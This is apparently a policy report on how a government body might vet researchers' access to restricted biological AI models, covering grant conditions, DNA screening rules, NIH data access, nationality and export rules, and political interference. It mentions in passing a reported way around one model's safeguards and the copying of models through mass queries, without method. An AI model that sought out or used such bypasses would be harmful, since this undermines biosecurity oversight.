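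A condition is legally safest when it applies only to the work the government funds. In 2013 the Supreme Court ruled that the government could not require American groups fighting AIDS abroad to adopt a policy against prostitution in return for funding, because the rule controlled what they said outside the funded programme. If a model's answers count as speech, a condition on how Duarte uses her own subscription at home would be easier to challenge than one on her grant work.

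### The May 2025 order

The strictest conditions on biology come from Executive Order 14292, which President Trump signed on 5 May 2025. It targets "dangerous gain-of-function research", which broadly means experiments that could make a pathogen more harmful, more transmissible or harder to treat, with serious consequences for society. The order, published as the White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), tells agencies to put four terms in every life-science grant and contract:

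- The recipient agrees that compliance is "material" to the government's decision to pay.
- The recipient certifies that it takes no part in certain risky research abroad that breaks the order's rules.
- A researcher's violation may count as a violation by the employer.
- A violation may end current funding at once and bring up to five years' exclusion from federal life-science grants.

The word "material" refers to the False Claims Act, under which someone who knowingly makes a false claim for federal money can owe three times the government's loss, plus penalties. Whistleblowers can bring these cases and keep part of what the government recovers. The term doesn't guarantee that the government would win, because the Supreme Court held in Universal Health Services v. Escobar (2016) that such a label is only one piece of evidence and that it also matters whether the government actually refuses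 to pay over similar breaches.

The detailed rules came more than a year later, in the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). Suppose Duarte learns from an AI model which mutations would let influenza escape her vaccine. The policy does not prohibit purely computational work like this unless it involves a country, institution or person on a government list of concern. But if she then wants federal money to make a virus with those mutations, the policy applies, because its list of dangerous outcomes includes making a vaccine less effective.

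A researcher applying for funding would have to state in writing whether her project is, or could become, dangerous gain-of-function research, and her university would certify her answer. If the project might qualify, she and a university committee of at least five experts would analyse its risks and benefits. A new federal review body would then have about 90 days to make a recommendation to the funding agency, or 30 days in urgent cases. If her work later unexpectedly became dangerous gain-of-function research, she would have to stop immediately and report it within 24 hours.

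The government could extend this process to AI by adding a question about restricted models to the form. But the process examines the project and does little to check the person. A vetting host would learn that experts had considered Duarte's plan, which would help it judge her purpose, but it would not learn whether she had a criminal record.

The policy is not yet fully in effect. In July 2026, NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) announced that projects already flagged as potentially dangerous would stay paused until NIH issued its own requirements. One passage of the policy gives agencies 120 days to write guidance and another gives them 180, so the deadline is either 17 November 2026 or 16 January 2027. NIH does not appear to have met the earlier date.

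Little is known about compliance. NIH required grant recipients to search their portfolios for dangerous projects by 30 June 2025, according to CITI Program, a research training provider. Under the July 2026 policy, the review body may audit up to 25% of researchers' statements that their work isn't dangerous, but it doesn't have to audit any. A researcher who fails to recognise and report a danger risks five years without federal funding, so many may report harmless projects to avoid punishment, which could leave reviewers less time for the risky ones.

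A new administration can also easily replace funding conditions. Universities had already prepared for the Biden administration's policy on dangerous research when Trump's order stopped it the day before it was due to take effect, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*.

### The rule on buying DNA

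The government also uses grants to influence companies that sell synthetic DNA, including those that receive no grants. This is the closest precedent for using research funding to influence AI providers.

In April 2024, the White House science office made federal life-science funding conditional on researchers buying synthetic DNA, and machines that make it, only from suppliers that follow its screening framework, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. The May 2025 order gave the office 90 days to revise or replace the framework. In July 2025, the administration's AI Action Plan called for extending the condition to every institution that receives federal funding for scientific research, and for enforcement that does not rely on voluntary statements of compliance.

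The 90 days ran out in August 2025. In a June 2026 letter to the science office, Senator Jon Ossoff (2026) wrote that more than 400 days had passed since the order and that it was unclear whether a new framework existed. The White House issued one on 5 November 2026. It will take full effect in October 2027, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*.

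Under the new policy, anyone with federal life-science funding must buy from certified suppliers. A certified supplier has to verify its customers, keep records for at least eight years and screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of DNA. It must use screening software that NIST has tested, and the software's operators will report flagged orders to authorities such as the FBI. New benchtop machines, which print DNA inside a laboratory, must run only jobs that the screening software has authorised. The penalties are those in the May 2025 order, so one scientist's purchase could endanger a whole university's funding.

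The policy adopts the AI Action Plan's demand for verification but not its wider scope, covering only life-science funding. Biosecurity experts see other gaps, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王方, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by Science. Kevin Esvelt of MIT warned that an attacker could order pieces shorter than 50 nucleotides from several suppliers and join them. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that the rule for benchtop machines leaves out those already in use. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but said NIST had a lot to do in a short time and might not get the money.

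It is too early to know how well laboratories and suppliers will comply. In *It’s Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack describes the industry's current arrangements as "largely an honor system". He runs a DNA company that pays for screening, so he would benefit if the government made his competitors pay for it too.

For AI, a similar condition could require grant recipients to buy restricted biology functions only from providers that follow the host's decisions for all their users. OpenAI and Anthropic would then have to vet private customers too, to keep selling those functions to federally funded universities. The condition might work better for AI than for DNA. NTI points out that DNA suppliers with only private customers have little reason to pay for screening, whereas the few companies with the most capable AI models all want universities as customers. The condition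 could also influence foreign companies. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that American market rules could spread DNA screening abroad without a treaty, because foreign suppliers want American customers.

Open-weight models would be the biggest gap. A laboratory can download one for free, so there may be no seller to certify and no purchase for the grants office to notice.

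### NIH as the vetting host

NIH could host the vetting as well as make it a condition of funding. Its system for sharing sensitive genetic data already has some of the parts a host would need.

Suppose Duarte wants to find out why some people respond poorly to influenza vaccines, and needs human genomes from dbGaP, NIH's main database of genetic and health information. The process works like this:

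1. She submits a request that describes her project and the data she needs.
2. A signing official at her university reviews, approves and co-signs it, as described in NIH's *How to Request and Access Datasets from dbGaP*.
3. An NIH data access committee decides whether her project fits the limits on the data, which depend largely on what the people who gave their DNA consented to.
4. She and the university accept an agreement that sets out how she may use and protect the data.
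5. She normally gets access for a year, then reports on her work and asks to renew.

If she breaks the agreement, NIH can suspend or end her access. The university must report a security breach promptly.

The available figures on waiting times measure different parts of this process, so they can't show whether NIH has become faster since 2014. Of the 80 survey respondents in *Practical Barriers and Ethical Challenges in Genetic Data Sharing* (2014) who had used dbGaP, 30 had waited less than three months from starting their first application to receiving the data, and another 30 had waited three to four months. *Barriers to accessing public cancer genomic data* (2019), which draws on experience at the University of California, Santa Cruz, gives an average of two to three months for straightforward requests for controlled data and up to six months for complicated ones. Some of that time went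 on reviews by the university's own lawyers. *Genetic variants in recurrent euploid pregnancy loss* (2026) reports that the NIH committee typically responds within several weeks, which doesn't include the time the university takes.

The system also takes up a lot of researchers' time. The Federal Register (2026) estimates that they will spend a total of 9,784 hours a year filling in dbGaP's forms, roughly the equivalent of five full-time jobs. That does not include the time NIH's committees spend reading the forms.

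An AI vetting service could overwhelm committees like these. In *Achieving Procedural Parity in Managing Access to Genomic and Related Health Data*, a worldwide survey of data access committee members, 57% of the committees received fewer than ten requests a month and only 17% more than 100. Most members (71%) said their job descriptions did not explicitly include this work. If NIH vetted 100,000 AI users every three years, it would receive about 2,800 applications a month, or 100 each for 28 committees. Yearly renewals, as in dbGaP, would raise the total to about 8,300 a month.

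NIH could reuse the signing officials, the online application system and the standard agreement. The signing officials would be especially useful because they can confirm where an applicant works and commit the university to a set of rules. NIH's *Controlled-Access Data Repository Guidebook* (2025) also sets out security standards for organisations that store sensitive data. These standards could help if the government hosted biological design tools on its own computers.

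The committees' expertise would be harder to reuse. They mainly protect the people whose DNA is in the database, so they ask whether a project respects consent and privacy. A committee reviewing Duarte's AI use would have to judge whether someone could turn her results into a weapon, which takes knowledge of virology and biosecurity. NIH bars some foreign users by country, but vetting individuals would also require the FBI to search security records.

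NIH does not yet have a single access system that it could expand to include AI vetting. FASEB (2026), a federation of biology societies, says that NIH's databases are spread across many institutes and use several different access systems. NIH (2025) has proposed one policy for all of them, and FASEB suggests also merging some of the databases. Adding AI vetting before NIH finishes this work would probably slow both projects.

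NIH's data rules offer some evidence that universities enforce conditions on themselves. In October 2025, Wake Forest's research institute announced a temporary pause in access to dbGaP and similar databases because its computers did not yet meet NIH's new security standards, which include 110 controls (Wake Forest CTSI, *Important Update on NIH Data Access and Security Compliance*, 2025). The pause also shows how a new rule can stop honest research.

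### Who would a condition miss?

A funding condition does not apply to a start-up funded by private investors, a drug company with no federal grants or a biologist working alone at home. Some of these people may be more dangerous than Duarte, because no biosafety committee or grants office watches their work.

There is no published figure for the share of biological AI users without federal funding, but research spending gives a very rough idea. In 2022, businesses paid for about three-quarters of American research and development and the federal government for less than a fifth, according to National Science Foundation statistics. But these figures cover every field, and much of drug companies' spending goes on clinical trials, which may not need a restricted model.

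A funding condition can also cover research the government doesn't pay for. Under the July 2026 policy, a university with federal life-science funding must check all its life-science research for dangerous gain-of-function work, whoever pays for it. Each year, it must also report any privately funded cases to its main federal funder. Duarte could not avoid the policy by moving her experiment to a foundation grant at the same university.

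The government accepts that it needs Congress to reach researchers it doesn't fund. The May 2025 order gave officials 180 days to propose any laws necessary to control dangerous research that isn't federally funded. The July 2026 policy still describes this as something for a working group to explore. NTI wants Congress to combine two bipartisan bills into a law that covers every DNA supplier, whether or not the buyer has a grant.

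Until Congress acts, a host agency could accept voluntary applications from people without grants, and providers could require them to get the same approval as grant holders. A start-up would then face the same check as a university, but the requirement would come from the provider's terms of service, and the provider could drop it at any time.

### The funder's conflict of interest

If NIH ran the vetting, it would be judging some applicants whose research it had already funded. It might go easier on Duarte because refusing her could delay results from a project it chose to fund. A privately funded competitor would not have that advantage. NIH also employs scientists, so it would sometimes vet its own staff, as do the departments that run the select agent programme.

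The opposite problem is that a group that loses access to a model could lose its funding too. Suppose OpenAI reports suspicious questions from a student in Duarte's laboratory and the host suspends the group. If the suspension also breached the terms of her grant, Duarte could lose the money that pays the student and everyone else before anyone had established what happened. Her university might also face penalties, which would give it a reason to abandon her quickly. An unrelated dispute over a grant could also end her access to the model. NIH ended more than 2,500 grants between March and June 2025, and judges ordered it to reverse some of the cuts, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS to stop funding ‘dangerous’ life sciences research*.

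The usual reply is to separate funding from oversight. The July 2026 policy partly does this through a single review body whose members must confirm that they have no conflicts of interest. But the funding agencies set the body up, and it only makes recommendations to them. HHS went further with scientific misconduct in 1992, when it moved oversight of cases out of NIH and into an office that awards no research grants in biology.

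A vetting office could have its own director, budget and reviewers. NIH's grant staff would learn only whether Duarte's approval was valid. One official could use her grant papers to confirm that the project was real, then remove the funder's name before a specialist judged the research plan.

Separate offices would prevent the double punishment only if the rules also separated the consequences. A suspension should stop Duarte from using the restricted functions and leave the rest of her grant alone. NIH could take her funding if it proved, in a separate process with its own appeal, that she had lied on her application or deliberately shared her account. If a student made an honest mistake, the laboratory would then lose some time with the model but keep its five years of funding.

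The office could also publish separate refusal rates for NIH grantees and other applicants. A gap wouldn't prove favouritism, because NIH rejects many weak projects before awarding grants. Outside scientists could test for bias by reviewing a sample of approved and refused plans without knowing who funded the work.

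## How would foreign nationals be treated?

American biology depends heavily on scientists from abroad, so a vetting host would have to decide whether and how foreign citizenship affects access. Most of the candidate agencies already have rules on foreign nationals and would probably apply them to AI. Some of these rules are based on citizenship, and others on where people live, where they are at the time, or who employs them.

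Four fictional applicants show how much the choice of agency matters. Chen Yue is a Chinese citizen on a temporary visa and a postdoc in Duarte's laboratory. Leila Karimi, who works in the same building, is an Iranian citizen with US permanent residence (a green card). Hannah Reed is a British researcher in London, and Grace Wanjiru is a Kenyan virologist in Nairobi. None has a criminal record, and all want to use a restricted model to study influenza.

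### What each agency looks at

The select agent programme bars nationals of countries on the US list of states that sponsor terrorism, unless they are permanent residents of the United States. Under the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, a restricted person who knowingly possesses a select agent can go to prison for up to ten years. Iran has been on the list since 1984, and China is not on it. Chen and Karimi could therefore both apply to work with the 1918 virus. A colleague who had just arrived from Tehran on a student visa could not, whatever her record or project.

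NIH decides who can request controlled-access data based on where their institution is. Since April 2025, it has barred institutions in China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela from its controlled-access databases, as its *Implementation Update* (2025) announced. The ban also ended projects already under way, according to Fierce Biotech's *NIH blocks researchers in China, Russia and other countries from multiple databases*. Chen can still request data because her university is in the United States, but her former supervisor in Wuhan cannot. An American working in the same building as her former supervisor could not request data either.

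NIH took its list of countries from a Justice Department rule on sensitive data about Americans. That rule has the most detailed definitions of all. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Data Security Program* (2025) bars Americans from giving "covered persons" access to bulk human 'omic data, meaning data on people's genes, proteins and related molecules. For genomic data, "bulk" means data on more than 100 US persons. A foreign individual is a covered person if she lives mainly in one of the six countries, works for one of their governments, or works for a company that the rule covers. If Reed took a job in London with a firm half owned by a Chinese company, she would become a covered person even though her citizenship and address stayed the same.

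Anyone physically in the United States counts as a US person under the rule, even a citizen of a country of concern, as the Code of Federal Regulations' *United States person or U.S. person* confirms with an example. A scholar who lives in Shanghai is therefore not a covered person during a month in Boston, but becomes one on leaving the country, according to LexBlog. The department can also name an individual as a covered person wherever she is.

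The data rule would seldom affect influenza research directly, because it excludes pathogen-specific data and exempts some federally funded research that would otherwise break it. But a vetting host might copy the rule's definitions, because they distinguish a Chinese scientist in Boston from one who works for a government laboratory in Beijing.

The Energy Department's national laboratories could host biological design tools, as Rivera suggested. The department reviews foreign nationals before they visit its laboratories or use their computer systems, and it generally counts permanent residents as foreign nationals. A stricter law took effect in April 2025 for the three nuclear weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. It bars citizens of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from non-public areas unless the department grants a waiver, though it appears to exempt permanent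 residents.

So Chen could handle Ebola virus at a university if the FBI cleared her, but she could not enter an ordinary office at Livermore. Even citizens of allied countries can get extra scrutiny. In 2025 the Department of Energy added South Korea to its list of sensitive countries.

### Is using a model an export?

The Commerce Department, which houses the AI testing center, also enforces export controls. Under its rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States is a "deemed export" to the country where that person most recently became a citizen or permanent resident. If Duarte showed Chen controlled technology in the laboratory, it would legally count as an export to China. Karimi has a green card, so she is not a foreign person under these rules. She is also exempt under the separate rules on arms exports, but for foreign persons those rules count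 every citizenship, past or present. If someone was born an Iranian citizen and later became British, Commerce would count only the British citizenship, while both would count under the arms rules.

Universities rarely need licences for their own results because the export rules exempt fundamental research, which broadly means basic or applied research that scientists intend to publish. A presidential directive from 1985 supports the same policy. The exemption covers what researchers produce but not controlled technology that a company supplies to them. If a model's answer counted as controlled technology, Chen's plans to publish would not by themselves let OpenAI give her that answer.

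A laboratory can also lose the exemption by accepting limits on what it may publish. If a vetting host required users to keep a model's answers secret, laboratories could need export licenses for the first time.

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department applied export controls to AI model access, telling Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5 (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). The order applied worldwide, including to Anthropic's own foreign employees. The government was worried about hacking rather than biology, after Amazon reported a way around Fable's safeguards (Gold, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic disputed the danger, saying in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that other public models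 could find the same software flaws.

Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it turned off both models for everyone. The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* points out that people do not give their nationality when they register for a cloud AI service, that a cheap privacy tool can hide their location, and that an American user could forward the answers to a foreigner.

Two weeks later the department let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the letter, which also exempted these organisations' "foreign national employees". Foreign nationals' access then depended on whether their employer was on the list, regardless of their nationality. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June.

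The legal basis for the order is doubtful. Mayer Brown cites three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. A bill in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests it may not already have that power. The department also relied on a rule about military intelligence in particular countries, including China and Russia, to restrict people from every country. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued.

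The argument for the department's position is that a rival can send a model huge numbers of questions and train a copy on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* replies that the user never sees the model's weights or code, and that the rules do not treat ordinary software as a deemed export merely because somebody could, with great effort, work out its source code.

Even if access to the model is not an export, an individual answer from it could be controlled technology. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* argues that this is already possible in some cases, such as tests of a model's knowledge of weapons. If Chen needed a licence, the application would cover her alone, and her employer would have to keep her away from the controlled work until the government decided. Existing exceptions let nationals of some partner countries see certain technology without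 a licence, but no comparable exception covers Chinese nationals.

A vetting host would make a nationality ban much easier to enforce, because it would have a copy of every user's passport. The June order failed to separate foreigners from Americans, so it interrupted everyone's work and gave Anthropic's American customers a reason to object. With a host's records, a later order could cut off Chen without interrupting the rest of her laboratory.

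### The four applicants compared

The table assumes that each applicant meets every requirement unrelated to nationality or location. The export row shows what would happen if a court accepted that using a model is an export of controlled technology.

| Rule, and what decides | Chen, Chinese postdoc in the US | Karimi, Iranian with a green card | Reed, British, in London | Wanjiru, Kenyan, in Nairobi |
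|---|---|---|---|---|
| Select agents: citizenship and permanent residence | Can apply | Can apply because of her green card | Cannot apply from abroad | Cannot apply from abroad |
| NIH controlled data: location | Can apply | Can apply | Can apply | Can apply |
| Justice Department data rule: location, residence and employer | Not covered while in the US | Not covered | Not covered, unless her employer is | Not covered, unless her employer is |
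| Export rules: citizenship, permanent residence and location | Export to China | No export while in the US | Export to the UK | Export to Kenya |
| June 2026 order, before the exemptions: citizenship and permanent residence | Licence needed | No licence needed | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| Nuclear weapons laboratories: mainly citizenship | No entry without a waiver | Probably outside the ban, but reviewed | Reviewed | Reviewed |
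| Research visit to a British university: citizenship | Needs approval in sensitive subjects | Needs approval in sensitive subjects | No approval needed | Needs approval in sensitive subjects |

Chen's treatment would vary the most. The CDC and NIH would treat her as an ordinary applicant, but the Energy Department would treat her as a security risk. Karimi's green card gives her nearly the same standing as a US citizen under most of the US rules, but it would not help her in Britain, which would treat her as an Iranian national.

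Reed and Wanjiru get the same answers under every American rule in the table. Their treatment would probably still differ in practice, because an American official could check Reed's past far more easily than Wanjiru's.

OpenAI lists no nationality requirement for its biology programme. A government host that added one could therefore exclude scientists whom OpenAI would accept today.

### Britain's approval scheme

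Britain vets researchers by nationality through its Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS). The scheme began in 2007 with postgraduate students, and the Foreign Office, which runs it, added researchers in 2021. It covers subjects, including some areas of biology, that could help someone develop advanced conventional weapons or weapons of mass destruction.

Foreign nationals need a certificate before they can get a visa to study or do research in a covered subject. Citizens of the European Union, Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway, Switzerland, the United States, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, Singapore and South Korea are exempt.

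Suppose Wanjiru wants to spend a year in Pryce's laboratory in Wales. In her application, she describes the project and lists her education, previous jobs, publications, referees and source of funding. The application is free. If she moves to another university or changes her research substantially, she has to apply again.

This is closer than the select agent check to the scientific review a vetting host would need, because officials look at the project as well as the person. They also do it before she arrives, when most of her records are still in Kenya.

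Official guidance has told students to allow about 30 working days, and longer in some cases. Target times for researchers have often been shorter. Some applicants have waited for months, and universities have complained of losing recruits to jobs elsewhere. The evidence is mostly individual cases, and no statistics include scientists who never applied because they had heard about the delays.

Refusals rose from 13 in 2016 to 128 in 2020 and 1,104 in 2022, according to figures The Guardian obtained. Part of the increase may be due to the addition of researchers in 2021, so the totals do not measure how much stricter officials became. Refused applicants can ask for a review, but they receive little explanation of the decision and may not know which fact to dispute.

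An American host could copy ATAS's questions but not its exemptions. ATAS does not screen a German extremist or Pryce. That makes some sense for a visa check, which applies only to foreigners, but a vetting service for AI has to cover domestic users too.

### Is nationality a useful signal?

Nationality is easy to check and has some value in vetting, because some governments put pressure on their citizens abroad, who may have relatives at home or passports to renew. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires its citizens to support the state's intelligence work. Even an honest researcher might find it hard to refuse an official who knew where her parents lived.

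But nationality is very weak evidence about any one applicant. Suppose, for illustration, that one applicant in 10,000 is dangerous, and that applicants from a certain country are ten times as likely to be. A ban on applicants from that country would still exclude 999 harmless people for every dangerous one.

A nationality rule would seriously hinder biology research. Misty Heggeness and colleagues found in 2014 census data that about half of US biomedical scientists were born abroad. Many of them have since become citizens or permanent residents, so the rule would affect a smaller share. It would affect junior scientists most. More than half of the science and engineering postdocs at American universities hold temporary visas, according to National Science Foundation surveys, and postdocs do much of the daily work that a laboratory would use a model for.

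A nationality rule would also miss domestic attackers. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an American-born scientist at an Army laboratory, sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. He died in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, and a National Academies review later found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from. If the FBI was right, the attacker would have passed every nationality test in the table.

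Governments restrict access by nationality mainly because they fear other governments, but vetting alone is unlikely to stop a foreign state. A state that wanted answers from an American model could recruit an American with a clean record, or ask someone with an approved account to pass them on. Stopping a rival AI company from copying a model is a better reason to look at foreign ties, though the provider would learn more from the volume and pattern of a researcher's questions than from the researcher's nationality.

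If the host refused Chen access to the restricted model, she could switch to an open-weight one, and the host and OpenAI would lose the chance to monitor her questions.

Just Security recommends looking at a person's contacts and conduct instead. The idea comes from the arms export rules, which let a company screen foreign employees for "substantive contacts" with certain countries. These include regular travel there, business ties and continuing contact with those countries' agents or nationals. Just Security would also match the depth of the check to the harm a person could do. Most employees of an AI company would need only a check of their status and a search of government lists, while the few who could copy a model's weights would get a much closer examination.

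This is a better test, though in practice it could become a nationality rule. Chen phones her mother in Chengdu every Sunday, which is continuing contact with a Chinese national, and almost every recent immigrant would have similar ties. A host should ask about relationships that create an obligation, such as a second job at a foreign military university, a scholarship that requires her to return, or a contract that gives someone else rights to her results. Unlike her place of birth, a second job is something she could give up, so the host could make that a condition of approval.

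A presidential memorandum in June 2026 told national security agencies to build partnerships with willing AI companies, which could include help with vetting personnel. Just Security suggests that the government could withhold sensitive intelligence from the company and give it only a recommendation about access. This proposal concerns AI companies' own staff. A host could vet outside biologists in the same way, but it would then also need a procedure for contesting its recommendations.

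### Records in another country

An FBI search works best on someone who has lived in the United States for years. If Chen arrived eight months ago, the bureau might find little beyond her visa and fingerprints. She would pass because there were almost no records to search, but a provider that saw only "passed" would think her result was as reliable as that of a colleague who grew up in Ohio.

The host could ask her for a police certificate, as the US government does when people apply to immigrate. Kenya issues certificates of good conduct, so Wanjiru could probably get one. The host would have to make sure that it was genuine and covered everywhere she had lived. It would also need to know which offences the certificate leaves out, since countries differ in how long they keep old convictions on record. The certificate would cover only the past, and the FBI would receive no automatic alert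 if Nairobi police arrested Wanjiru the following month.

Some governments could answer directly. The US has agreements with Portugal and many other countries that let police compare fingerprints in serious criminal matters. The countries negotiated these agreements for policing and border security, and might need to amend them before a vetting host could use them. An agreement to accept British checks would largely solve the problem for Reed. Interpol would be of limited help because it mainly circulates information about wanted people and does not keep a complete record of countries' convictions.

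Sometimes the host should not ask a researcher's home government for information. If Karimi had left Iran after criticising its government, an inquiry would tell that government where she worked and what she wanted to do. The reply might also be worthless, because a hostile government could give a clean record to its own agent and invent a conviction for a dissident. The host would do better to rely on her years in the United States, her employer and people who had worked with her.

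Missing records can easily amount to an unofficial nationality ban for scientists like Wanjiru in poorer countries. CEPI, an international coalition that funds vaccines against epidemics, is trying to avoid this with an AI platform it is building for vaccine development, which will have tiers of access and stricter verification for riskier functions. According to Carter and Olsen's *Biosecurity-by-Design for CEPI's Pandemic Preparedness Engine*, CEPI wants to set clear, objective criteria in advance so that responsible users anywhere can get access. Participants at a workshop in Nairobi in March 2026 asked that decisions about trusted users take account of local context.

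Those two aims can conflict. A rule that requires every applicant to have ten publications or a certain kind of committee is objective, but it could exclude a good Kenyan laboratory that works mostly for the health ministry. The host could publish one standard and accept several kinds of evidence for it. Wanjiru might show that she belonged to a real influenza laboratory with a surveillance contract, a letter from a national research institute and a video call with colleagues who knew her work.

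That evidence would establish who Wanjiru is and what she does, but would not replace a criminal record check. The approval should state which countries' records the host searched, so that a provider does not take a lack of records as proof that she has no convictions. She could start with six months' access to the functions she needs for vaccine design, and be monitored more closely than Reed. When she applied to renew, the host could judge her partly by how she had used the model.

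## How could politics affect who is approved?

A government can also treat applicants unequally without a rule about nationality. It could replace the people who decide, rewrite the criteria, intervene in individual cases, or punish a university or an AI company by cutting off its researchers' access. Since 2025 the US government has done something similar to each of these, mostly outside biology. There is no public evidence that it has interfered in a decision about an individual biologist's access to an AI model.

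### Replacing the people who decide

The federal AI testing center, now called CAISSI, has had three leaders since April 2026. The White House removed the first, Collin Burns, four days after he started, according to Transformer. Several outlets agree that he was removed, but the accounts of the motive come from anonymous sources. Financial Express' *Who is Chris Fall?* cites a Washington Post account that the White House acted after it realised Burns had worked for Anthropic, which was then in a dispute with the administration.

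The concern behind that was reasonable, since Burns would have been in charge of testing his former employer's models. But the usual remedy is to keep an official out of cases that involve a conflict, and the government could have looked at his career before giving him the job.

His successor, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. He resigned in July after three months. The administration gave no reason, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*, so his departure is weak evidence of interference. Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, has been acting director since then.

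In June, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials told the center to stop publishing reports on models while the administration carried out Executive Order 14409, according to anonymous sources in Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Some officials saw this as a struggle over who controls model testing, because they thought the order gave a new group the work the center was already doing. A White House spokeswoman said that numerous agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda and working closely together. The center was still not publishing its research in November.

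In October The Information reported a plan to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA. They would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the White House science director. A White House official said problems coordinating with the Commerce Department had shown that the center's leaders needed to be closer to where the White House makes decisions about AI. A month later, two former officials told the Associated Press about the informal reporting to the White House. According to the AP story carried by ABC News, critics worry that officials could alter or mute the center's findings to please the technology industry, while others think being closer to the president could bring the center more influence and money.

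Nobody has shown that an official altered a test result, but the episode shows that the center's leadership has little protection. If the center ran the vetting, an applicant who had once worked for a company the president disliked would have reason to worry.

The health agencies have had similar trouble. In 2020 the White House placed two political appointees with no public health background at the CDC to try to control what it said about COVID-19, according to AP's *White House puts political operatives at CDC to try to control info*. AP's sources were anonymous, and it could not establish how much the two had affected the agency's work. In June 2025 Health Secretary Kennedy dismissed all 17 members of the committee that advises the CDC on vaccines, saying it had too many conflicts of interest. That August the White House fired the CDC's director, Susan Monarez, less than a month after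 she took office. She testified that Kennedy had told her to approve the new committee's recommendations in advance, which he denied.

### Rewriting the criteria

A new government could influence who is approved by changing the rules that agency staff apply, without replacing the staff. In August 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to have senior political appointees review new research grants. The grants must, where applicable, "demonstrably advance the President's policy priorities". Scientists still review proposals, but under the order their recommendations are only advisory.

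NIH had already cancelled many existing grants that year because of their subjects, which included diversity, gender identity and vaccine hesitancy. In June 2025 a federal judge in Boston ruled that the directives behind hundreds of these cancellations were unlawful. The Supreme Court then voted 5–4 to let NIH stop paying the grants, because the researchers probably had to seek their money in a different court. A different 5–4 majority left the ruling against the directives in place.

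Approval to use biological AI isn't a payment, so Duarte could probably challenge a political criterion in an ordinary federal court, but she would first have to know that the criterion existed.

In August 2026, the White House finished a framework for testing new models under the June order. Its main problem is secrecy. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that the administration did not plan to publish the framework, and that the public did not know the thresholds or the list of trusted partners. Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) describes some of the contents. Developers would limit their own employees' access during the 30-day review, store the model in a high-security environment and log who used it. Officials from several parts of the administration would carry out the review, so no single agency would be responsible for the result.

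Neither the government nor a developer has to say that a review took place, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The non-profit Protect Democracy sued for documents about the framework, as Hale (2026) reported in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, and reached an agreement with the government in September. In November the administration declined to produce key documents anyway, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

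None of this proves that the framework contains political criteria, and it may be purely technical. But if the government vetted biologists under rules like these, it could add a ground for refusal and remove it days later without any applicant being able to tell.

### Intervening in single cases

The White House did influence who received restricted models in 2026. How much it influenced the choice of individual recipients is harder to establish.

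The evidence is strongest for Claude Mythos 5. CNA's *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to some US companies* describes a June letter from the Commerce Department that let Anthropic restore the model to certain trusted partners. Mint's *Trump administration clears Anthropic to roll out Claude Mythos 5* reports that Anthropic confirmed this and referred to an "approved set of providers". This proves that the government controlled who could use the model, but neither the letter nor Anthropic's statement shows who drew up the list, or that anyone got on it through political favour.

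OpenAI's GPT-5.6 is a slightly weaker case. *OpenAI acquiesces to White House worries about GPT 5.6* (Combs, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it was starting with a small group of partners at the government's request and had told the government who they were. This shows that the government influenced the size of the group, but reports that it also approved the names go further than OpenAI's statement. Sam Altman told employees that this arrangement was not the company's preferred long-term approach, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

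The evidence for an earlier objection comes mostly from unnamed officials. Lowenkron and Anderson, in *Anthropic plan to expand Mythos access opposed by White House*, cite one who said in April that the administration opposed giving the first Mythos model to about 70 more organisations. The reported reason was that Anthropic might not have enough computing power to serve them without slowing the government's own use. Anthropic replied that "compute is not a constraint" and that it was discussing additional users with the government, according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). The objection may have delayed access for some customers, but that is an inference.

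In July two people told CNBC that the administration was now dictating which organisations could use new models, and one said that it would have to explicitly approve the partners for future releases. A White House official denied this, saying that the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies". Both accounts appear in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). The denial is hard to reconcile with the Mythos 5 letter, though it could describe what the administration intended to do afterwards.

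Expert advice seems to have mattered little in the June decision, which Transformer calls the outcome of a "war of influence" among people the president listened to, including officials and business leaders. The testing center had apparently tested the model days earlier, but its findings had little effect.

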